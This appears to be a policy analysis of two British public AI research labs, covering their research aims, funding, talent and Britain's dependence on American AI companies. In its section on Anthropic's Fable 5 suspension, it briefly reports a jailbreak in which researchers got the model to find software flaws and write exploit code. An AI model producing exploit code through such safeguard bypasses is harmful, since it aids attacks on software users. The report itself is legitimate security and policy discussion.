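Oak Lab shows how quickly academic research can become commercial. Its co-founder Rich Sutton, who helped to pioneer reinforcement learning, developed a method called continual backprop with colleagues at the University of Alberta. The method keeps a network able to learn by regularly resetting a few of its least useful units. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind the method.

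Metis Reasoning appeared in London in October. One of its founders complained that models' arguments "basically can't be trusted" (Constantin, 2026, *Metis Reasoning*). The company also wants to eliminate hallucinations and is said to be raising a large funding round (Butcher, 2026, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*). Hallucination and unreliable reasoning are two of the three faults DSIT gave as reasons for the British scheme.

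Much of the labs' work therefore fails a literal reading of UKRI's test. Training large models without backpropagation is probably the best exception. Companies have studied it, including OpenAI in 2017 and the IT company Cognizant in 2025, but none of the start-ups in the table seems to have made it a main aim.

The literal test is too strict, though. Nobody knows how to make a machine learn continually, so a second or third team with a different method is useful. UKRI also told bidders not to duplicate what the large industrial labs emphasise, which is an easier requirement to meet. The bigger problem is that investors have just shown they will fund some very speculative AI research, which weakens UKRI's argument about market failure.

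The government is one of those investors. Its Sovereign AI unit and the British Business Bank both put money into Ineffable (Jenkins-Smalley, 2026, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI*). Funding both Ineffable and the lab isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the first gives the government a stake in a company and the second gives it published research. But the lab is then worthwhile only if the universities offer something that Ineffable does not.

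### What does public money add?

Openness is the most obvious answer, but some companies are open too. *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) reports that AMI plans to publish research and contribute open-source tools while selling licences to its technology.

A university lab with a grant has more protection from a change of strategy than a company lab does, at least after it passes the stage gate. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. LeCun created Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab. Becher writes that he left because he felt the company's push into generative AI was sidelining research on world models. Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, including some at that lab.

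Public money also puts researchers under less pressure to build a product. AMI's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, expects the company to need about a year to develop its first technology that it can use in a product. SOFAIR and BOLD have no such deadline, although commercial pressure on them will grow as they seek industry money.

They can also publish failures. If BOLD spends two years on a replacement for backpropagation and finds that it stops working in networks above a certain size, other researchers can avoid the same mistake. A start-up would have little reason to tell its competitors, and might have to reassure its investors. A well-run lab is much more likely to produce negative results like this than the breakthroughs ministers want.

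The training has value even if the research fails. At least 20 doctoral students will learn to run large experiments on a national supercomputer, which few British students can do. Many will probably go on to work for companies, including some in the table.

### Can a small group still discover something important?

Foerster accepts that Britain cannot win the AI race "simply by trying to outspend" the largest technology companies, the University of Oxford reported in June. But a good idea can save more money than a small lab could spend, and several such ideas have come from universities.

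The most famous example is from 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual image recognition contest. Its answers were wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry, and much of the field switched to neural networks as a result. The three researchers had trained their network in under a week on two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each.

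However, the $1,000 covered only the final experiment, and other people had already paid for most of what that experiment needed. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades, much of that time with public money, and the contest depended on a huge collection of images that another university team had labelled.

A second example is latent diffusion, which Robin Rombach and colleagues at two German universities published in December 2021 with a researcher from the company Runway. Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. A 512 by 512 pixel image with three colours per pixel contains 786,432 numbers, and changing all of them at every step takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues first compressed the image, so the model had to change only 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer.

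The start-up Stability AI then paid for the computing to train Stable Diffusion, a large model based on this method. Training took about 150,000 GPU hours and cost roughly $600,000, according to the company's founder. Either British lab could run that training today with less than a tenth of its annual computing time.

FlashAttention, published in 2022 by Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo, is closer to SOFAIR's interests. They noticed that when computing attention, chips spent much of their time moving numbers between slow and fast memory. Their program splits the calculation into blocks small enough to stay in fast memory and never stores the complete table of comparisons between tokens. It gives the same answer as standard attention and made training a small language model up to three times as fast. There is no published figure for the project's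 cost. Many developers now use FlashAttention or its successors, which have saved far more computing than a university could buy.

Those three cases date from a time when experiments at the frontier were much smaller. A more recent case is Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and a few collaborators described in December 2024. An optimiser turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters during training. A few directions often dominate those changes, so Muon evens them out. Jordan, working independently, tested it in a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each run took less than half an hour on eight H100 chips, or under four GPU hours.

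In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that an adapted version of Muon needed about half as much computation as the usual optimiser to reach the same performance. In July it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon. So, at least in 2025, a small team could still change how a leading company trained its largest model.

These examples are all successes, and nobody keeps a similar list of the academic ideas that went nowhere. They show that a breakthrough on this budget is possible, but give very little indication of how likely it is. They also suggest that a breakthrough would improve one part of a system that other people had already built, as latent diffusion, FlashAttention and Muon did. Replacing the whole system, which sometimes seems to be the aim of BOLD and SOFAIR, would be much harder.

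### Who pays to test an idea at scale?

Muon also illustrates the case against small budgets. Moonshot had to make two changes before the method worked well in larger models. When Moonshot later trained Kimi K2, some of the numbers in the attention layers grew out of control, a problem Jordan could not have discovered with eight chips, and the company had to develop another fix.

Neither British lab could run a test of that size without a company's help, and companies have many ideas of their own to test. A company that agreed might also find out how to make the method work in large models and keep that secret. The published version would still fail in them.

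The labs are at least far better equipped than most academics. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Most could use only a few GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. In 2021 the average AI model from industry was 29 times as large as the average academic one, according to a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson.

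Khandelwal and colleagues also reproduced a model with 1 billion parameters in 18 days on four A100 chips. Its original developers had used 64 chips for three days, but better software allowed the reproduction to use less than half the GPU hours. Still, a researcher who waits 18 days for each result can run only about 20 experiments a year, while a British lab could run hundreds at the same time.

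### Can the labs keep their researchers?

The scheme does much less about pay. BOLD offers its fellows up to £84,663 a year. OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, roughly 13 times as much. At that rate, the whole £60 million would pay nine people for six years.

The average overstates the gap for many researchers, because OpenAI's value has risen rapidly and a few awards were enormous. A new postdoc in Edinburgh wouldn't necessarily get such an offer, but the people most likely to make a breakthrough are also the most likely to be offered that kind of money. The New York Times reported that in 2025 Meta offered about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had worked at Ai2 and left a doctorate at the University of Washington. That is more than three times the maximum grant for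 both British labs.

Ahmed and colleagues found that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The inventors of the methods above also went into industry. Google bought Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's company within months of their success at ImageNet. Rombach joined Stability AI and later co-founded another company, and OpenAI hired Jordan.

London's start-ups may be a greater threat to the labs than American companies, because a researcher can join one without moving house. Ineffable hired four more of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues this year and secured computing from Google, according to Kahn. It can therefore offer some of what attracts people to BOLD, such as ambitious research and good computing, along with shares in a company worth about $5 billion.

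Some good researchers will still choose a university because they want to publish, teach or pick their own problems. Silver and Rocktäschel have held university posts while working at companies, so researchers who move to industry can keep some contact with universities. If a researcher publishes an important method and then leaves, the public still has the method, but the labs lose that person's next idea, which the new employer may keep secret.

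### What happens when AI does the research?

The history of small academic groups may also be a poor guide because companies now use AI to do some of their AI research. Anthropic's models already automate certain research tasks, and the company expects them to accelerate AI development "dramatically" soon, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*.

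This could help a small lab a great deal. SOFAIR and BOLD cannot hire hundreds of engineers, but they can pay for AI agents to write and debug code. Leading models cost up to about $10 for an average task in Artificial Analysis' tests, so a thousand such tasks would cost up to about £7,500. An agent might also write faster software for a new design, which would reduce the advantage transformers have from years of tuning.

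Computing power limits how many experiments the lab can run. Suppose a researcher spends 15 days writing the code for an experiment and five days running it. If AI cuts the coding time by 90%, the experiment takes six and a half days instead of 20, and the researcher can do about three times as many. But each experiment still needs the same number of GPU hours, so the lab would use up its allocation about three times as fast, whereas a company in the same position could buy more chips.

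Companies can also use their newest models before releasing them, and run thousands of agents to search for better methods. Ineffable's head of reinforcement learning, Junhyuk Oh, worked in 2025 on using AI to discover new learning algorithms. Kahn expects the company to use automated research. Foerster's group published work on the same problem in 2022, but it would struggle to stay ahead now by running a similar search with much less computing power.

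Automated research will therefore probably help the labs produce more but make it harder for them to discover something first. The disadvantage should be greatest where a computer can quickly score an idea, such as a faster optimiser. It should be smaller where an experiment needs people or a physical robot, since extra agents cannot speed up a person learning to work with an AI system. That strengthens the case for BOLD's research on cooperation between people and AI.

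## Does the scheme make Britain less dependent on American AI companies?

The scheme has not made Britain less dependent on American AI companies so far, because neither lab has released anything that a hospital or business could use instead of an American model. If the research succeeds, capable models could become easier to run on British machines. But the grants pay for only the early part of that work, and when ministers announced the lab, they did not present it as a route to independence.

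### Where did the idea come from?

In the March press release, *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, Narayan said he wanted the next big breakthroughs to be "made in Britain", but DSIT did not mention sovereign AI or reliance on American firms.

Journalists supplied the ideas that the lab would challenge the US and China and make Britain less dependent on American companies. Capacity's *UK launches £40m ‘Moonshot’ AI lab to challenge the US and China* (2026) appeared the same day. BOL News reported that the government wanted to rely less on "major American technology companies such as Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI". BTW Media attributed similar claims about technological independence to The News, a Pakistani newspaper. Much of this coverage probably goes back to Madhumita Murgia's report in the Financial Times. Narayan may have talked about independence in an interview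 for that report, though DSIT's release doesn't mention it.

The Sovereign AI Unit, a separate government body that invests in British AI companies, may have added to the confusion. Tech.eu described it in the same article as the lab. Narayan discussed the unit in a parliamentary debate on 10 March, six days after announcing the lab, but did not mention the lab, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026).

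By the time UKRI named the winners on 23 June, officials were also talking about dependence. Narayan spoke of "reducing reliance on others". Barber promised less dependence on "the small number of model providers", and Foerster hoped to secure Britain's "sovereign capability in AI". None of them mentioned the United States, though it appears in the title of Neowin's article, *UK funds £60M AI labs to challenge US tech dominance*.

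Eleven days before UKRI's announcement, an American government order had led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models, and they were still off on the day. The order may have influenced what people said then, but Kendall had already described AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies" in a speech that spring, which Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* reproduces in part. Officials came to expect the scheme to make Britain more independent, but there is little sign that UKRI designed the competition for that purpose, since it had let bidders choose their own topics in March.

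### What does "sovereign AI" mean?

Fortune (2026) called sovereign AI a "catch-all term" and noted that governments can use the lack of a settled definition to claim progress. At least three meanings matter here, and the labs look much more useful under some than others.

The most demanding definition of independence requires a country to own every layer of the technology, from chips and data centres to models and the software people use. Two university labs could supply part of one layer. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, calls self-sufficiency "a practically impossible feat". The Tony Blair Institute warns against trying to do everything at home, because frontier AI needs so much money, talent and energy.

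A more modest aim is guaranteed access, which means nobody can take a system away, whoever made it. A country can get this by keeping a copy of the model on its own computers, even if the model isn't open. Cohere, a Canadian company, installs its models in customers' own data centres and has no way to revoke them, according to Fortune.

British ministers prefer a third meaning, which is having enough leverage to choose. Narayan told a parliamentary committee in February that sovereignty meant "strategic leverage", enough to secure important supplies and protect the country's economy and security. In March Narayan described three steps towards it:

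1. Get enough of what AI needs, such as chips.
2. Buy from several suppliers, so that Britain can bargain.
3. Build British technology in the most important areas.

Narayan said at London Tech Week in June that Britain does not have to own every layer but needs enough leverage to make its own choices about the technologies that matter, Hazell reported. Kendall called this "building the best as well as using the best" in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*.

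Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, suggested as an example of leverage that if Britain led the world in predicting the shapes of proteins, Google might hesitate to switch off ChatGPT during a dispute over Greenland. ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, however, and leverage over one company may not help when another company, or the American government, makes the decision. Stanford HAI warns that partial control can create "a false sense of security" because the suppliers still have the advantage.

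Onwurah also asked Narayan whether Britain needed its own large language model. Narayan said the question had no yes-or-no answer, but that Britain might need some ability in small models or in distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). SOFAIR's plan for efficient open models fits that description fairly well.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government has cited national security in refusing to list the capabilities it wants Britain to have. This makes it hard to tell how much independence would be enough. In a written answer quoted by the House of Lords Library (2026), Narayan described the problem as relying on too few suppliers rather than on "any single country".

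### What happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same powerful model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only about 50 organisations could use it, mainly to find and fix security flaws in software.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality straight away, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

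In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

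Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent legal process. All the other models it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

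Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House to restore British access. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Narayan said national security and defence now came down to "a question of our AI capability".

In the House of Lords, Beeban Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies had made Britain vulnerable. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, also relied on the leverage theory in her reply. She said Britain should develop technologies "that no one else can do without", as Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reported.

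On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for what its letter called "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). These were American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

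Losing Fable 5 probably did little practical damage. The Next Web reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly lost tools they had built into their work, but the model had been available for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it. They could also still use Anthropic's older models.

The precedent set by the US order restricting Anthropic's models matters more. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described the order as the first effective use of what some Europeans had called a "kill switch". Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that when the controls on Anthropic ended,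 it was still unclear how the government would treat future models.

The order wasn't aimed at Britain, and it is much less clear that the US would deliberately cut off an ally. The US has done something similar to individuals. In 2025 Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to a Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions on him. But Matthias Bauer, who directs a European trade think tank, is "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would switch off digital services for the whole of Britain or Europe.

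The suspension still weakened the case for leverage. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped an American AI company test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Britain got no special treatment. In July, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised the government's approach in *Science diplomacy* (2026), warning that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access" (quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). Onwurah concluded that leverage "may not be sufficient", according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*.

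### Would the two labs have made any difference?

The labs could not have helped on 12 June 2026, because UKRI only named them 11 days later. A fairer test is to imagine a similar order in 2030, after SOFAIR has released a good model that runs on an office computer.

A council that used SOFAIR's model to summarise documents would not be affected, because its copy would work without an internet connection. A bank that used an American model to search millions of lines of code for security flaws would be worse off, because SOFAIR's model would probably be too weak to do this. SOFAIR has much less computing power than the large companies.

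However, the council could get the same protection from existing open-weight models. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, remained freely available during the suspension. Anthropic found that Kimi could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon researchers' report. American open-weight models, such as those OpenAI has published, would also protect the council, because the US government cannot switch off a copy on a computer in Leeds.

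Where a model comes from matters more for future versions than for existing copies. Moonshot or OpenAI could stop publishing models, or their governments could make them stop, and the existing copies would gradually go out of date. A defence company might refuse to use a Chinese model because hidden behaviour is so hard to detect. In those cases, it would help to have a British team that could keep improving an open model and explain how they had trained it. But Britain could get some of the same benefit by working with the Swiss universities behind Apertus.

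### What happens between a research paper and a working service?

If BOLD publishes a cheaper way to train AI and a hospital wants to use a model trained that way to draft letters to patients, someone still has to train a large enough model, find computers to run it, connect it to the hospital's records and test it for dangerous mistakes. The system will then need security fixes and updates for years, as well as someone to call when it fails at night, and a postdoc on a 14-month contract won't provide that support.

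| Stage | Do the labs' grants pay for it? | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| New methods and small experiments | Yes | Other research grants |
| Training a large model | Only as far as their public computing time allows | Industry partners |
| Designing and buying chips | No | AI hardware plan |
| Data centres to serve many users | No | Private companies and public cloud contracts |
| Turning a model into a product | Some help for spin-out companies | Investors, including the Sovereign AI fund |
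| Long-term maintenance | No dedicated money | Customers |

Britain relies heavily on American companies for data centres. Amazon has 40–50% of the British market for cloud services and Microsoft has about 30%, according to figures from the competition regulator that Onwurah gave in the March debate. A hospital that ran a British model on Amazon's computers would still depend on an American company. The research could reduce this dependence most directly by making AI less reliant on large data centres. SOFAIR plans to use widely available hardware, which would avoid the problem for small models, and BOLD also wants AI to work without huge central data centres.

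A British model also reduces dependence only if customers choose it. Onwurah told the debate that every AI model the public sector was deploying was proprietary, even though open ones were available. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) argues that public services tend to choose established technology companies, while British AI firms struggle to find the large early customers they need to grow. Britain then produces excellent research that overseas businesses use, and its public spending deepens the dependence ministers want to reduce.

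Burnham has promised to use public procurement to support British industry, and Narayan now attends cabinet and works in both the Cabinet Office and the new business department, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*. Changing what hospitals and councils buy could do more than either lab to reduce Britain's dependence on American AI companies in the next few years. It would also give the labs' work a better chance of reaching users.

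### What do the Sovereign AI fund and the hardware plan pay for?

The government has two much larger schemes for the later stages: the £500 million Sovereign AI fund and the £1.1 billion AI hardware plan. In the written answer on overseas AI providers, Narayan combined them into a figure of £1.6 billion for "sovereign AI capabilities". That figure does not include the labs, and it is separate from the £1.6 billion in UKRI's strategy.

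The government launched the Sovereign AI fund in April 2026, and James Wise of the investment firm Balderton chairs the unit that runs it. Companies can get investment, supercomputer time and fast visa decisions for the people they hire. In June the government doubled the computing power available to companies through the scheme, according to *A decisive shift to power British AI* (UK government). Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the fund should help British technology firms become "one of the options for government procurement" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

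The fund could invest in companies that develop the labs' research further. One of the four priorities Narayan gave for the unit in March was new model architectures, which is SOFAIR's main subject, so a company that grew out of either lab might be a good candidate.

Cosine, one of the companies chosen for the government's sovereign AI programme, is building something much closer to a replacement for Fable 5. It planned to deliver Lumen Sovereign, an AI coding model for customers such as banks and defence firms, in late 2026. BT, Lloyds and BAE Systems are among the companies helping to shape it. Cosine had raised only $8 million from investors, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*, and is trying to compete with much richer companies.

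The fund also has links to American technology companies. Kendall said it had invested in Isomorphic Labs, a London company created by Google's parent, Alphabet. The Sovereign AI Unit also has partnerships with Anthropic and Cohere, which the government hopes will give Britain a "stake" in frontier AI. Kidron has complained that some of the companies receiving investment or public computing are based in Silicon Valley. These links fit the leverage definition but would make little sense if the aim were to own every layer.

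The hardware plan, which the government published four days before the Fable 5 order, has four main parts:

- £750 million for the supercomputer due in 2030
- £120 million to help companies design and test new chips
- £80 million for training and skills
- up to £150 million for an investment fund run by Playground Global, an American firm

More than two-thirds of the money is therefore for one machine. That includes £400 million for specialised chips, mostly for inference (running models after training). The government has promised to spend £150 million of this on new chips that meet an agreed standard, so that start-ups know they will have a customer. The other £250 million is for later purchases, once the best designs have reached the market.

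BOLD's research could make these chips more useful. Training with evolution strategies consists mostly of running the model, so chips built for inference could in principle do much of it. There is no sign that BOLD has tried this with chips from British companies such as Fractile or Olix, but it would be a good experiment. If it worked, Britain might need fewer American chips for training as well as for everyday use.

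### Can research on American chips make Britain independent?

The scheme does not completely end Britain's dependence on American companies. The labs do most of their work on Nvidia chips in Bristol, and BOLD's main hardware partners are Nvidia and AMD. The US can restrict exports of advanced chips and related software, including some products made abroad with American technology. The chips already in Bristol would probably keep working during a dispute, but Britain might struggle to replace them or get support. British-designed chips would only partly solve this, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips.

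American companies also depend on British technology. The ordinary processors inside Isambard-AI's Nvidia superchips use designs from Arm, which is based in Cambridge. This is the sort of technology Baroness Lloyd had in mind. But the Japanese company SoftBank owns most of Arm, and a British government that tried to withhold its designs would seriously damage one of the country's most successful businesses, which makes them less useful as leverage.

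Hadsell's role as chair of the selection panel is a weaker objection, because it gives Google DeepMind no control over what the labs do. DeepMind is a better example of the problem, because its founders built a world-leading AI company in London and an American company then bought it. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee warned in November 2025 that Britain risked becoming an "incubator economy", whose promising companies grow elsewhere. Ministers could block some takeovers of the labs' spin-out companies, but they could not stop the researchers from taking jobs abroad.

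### Who gains if the labs publish everything?

American companies will be able to use the labs' published methods, often before British ones can. Suppose BOLD cuts the computing needed to train a model to a tenth. Publishing the method would not help Britain catch up, because a company with a thousand times as much computing power as a British lab would keep that advantage and could use the method to train an even better model.

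But an openly published discovery would reduce the cost of running a good enough model. If a hospital needed ten expensive servers to run a model safely, and a new design reduced that to one, the hospital might no longer need to rent the model from an American company. The hospital would benefit even if the same discovery also helped OpenAI. Open research is therefore much better at securing Britain's access to AI than at helping it overtake American companies.

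Published research is less useful for bargaining, because leverage depends on having something that others need and Britain could refuse to provide, and nobody can withhold a method that is already on the internet. Secrecy would give ministers more to bargain with, but it would also make the labs' models less useful to British hospitals and businesses and drive away researchers who want to publish. Patents might help in a few cases, though they would be hard to reconcile with the labs' promises of openness.

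The researchers who made the discovery are harder to replace than the paper because they know which variations failed and what to try next. They could also help British organisations adapt an open model quickly if an American one became unavailable. Narayan told MPs in March that the quality and scale of British skills would do more than anything else to decide where the country ends up. The researchers' expertise is probably the best argument that the scheme improves Britain's position, but the argument holds only if enough of them stay in Britain.

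Britain could also gain more by sharing the work with countries in the same position. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argued shortly before Burnham took office that a middle power gets leverage from its alliances as well as its own strengths. Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund suggests closer ties with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. Several governments could share the cost of training and maintaining an open model that none of them could easily afford alone, and each could keep its own copy. SOFAIR has promised open-source models, which would suit such a project.
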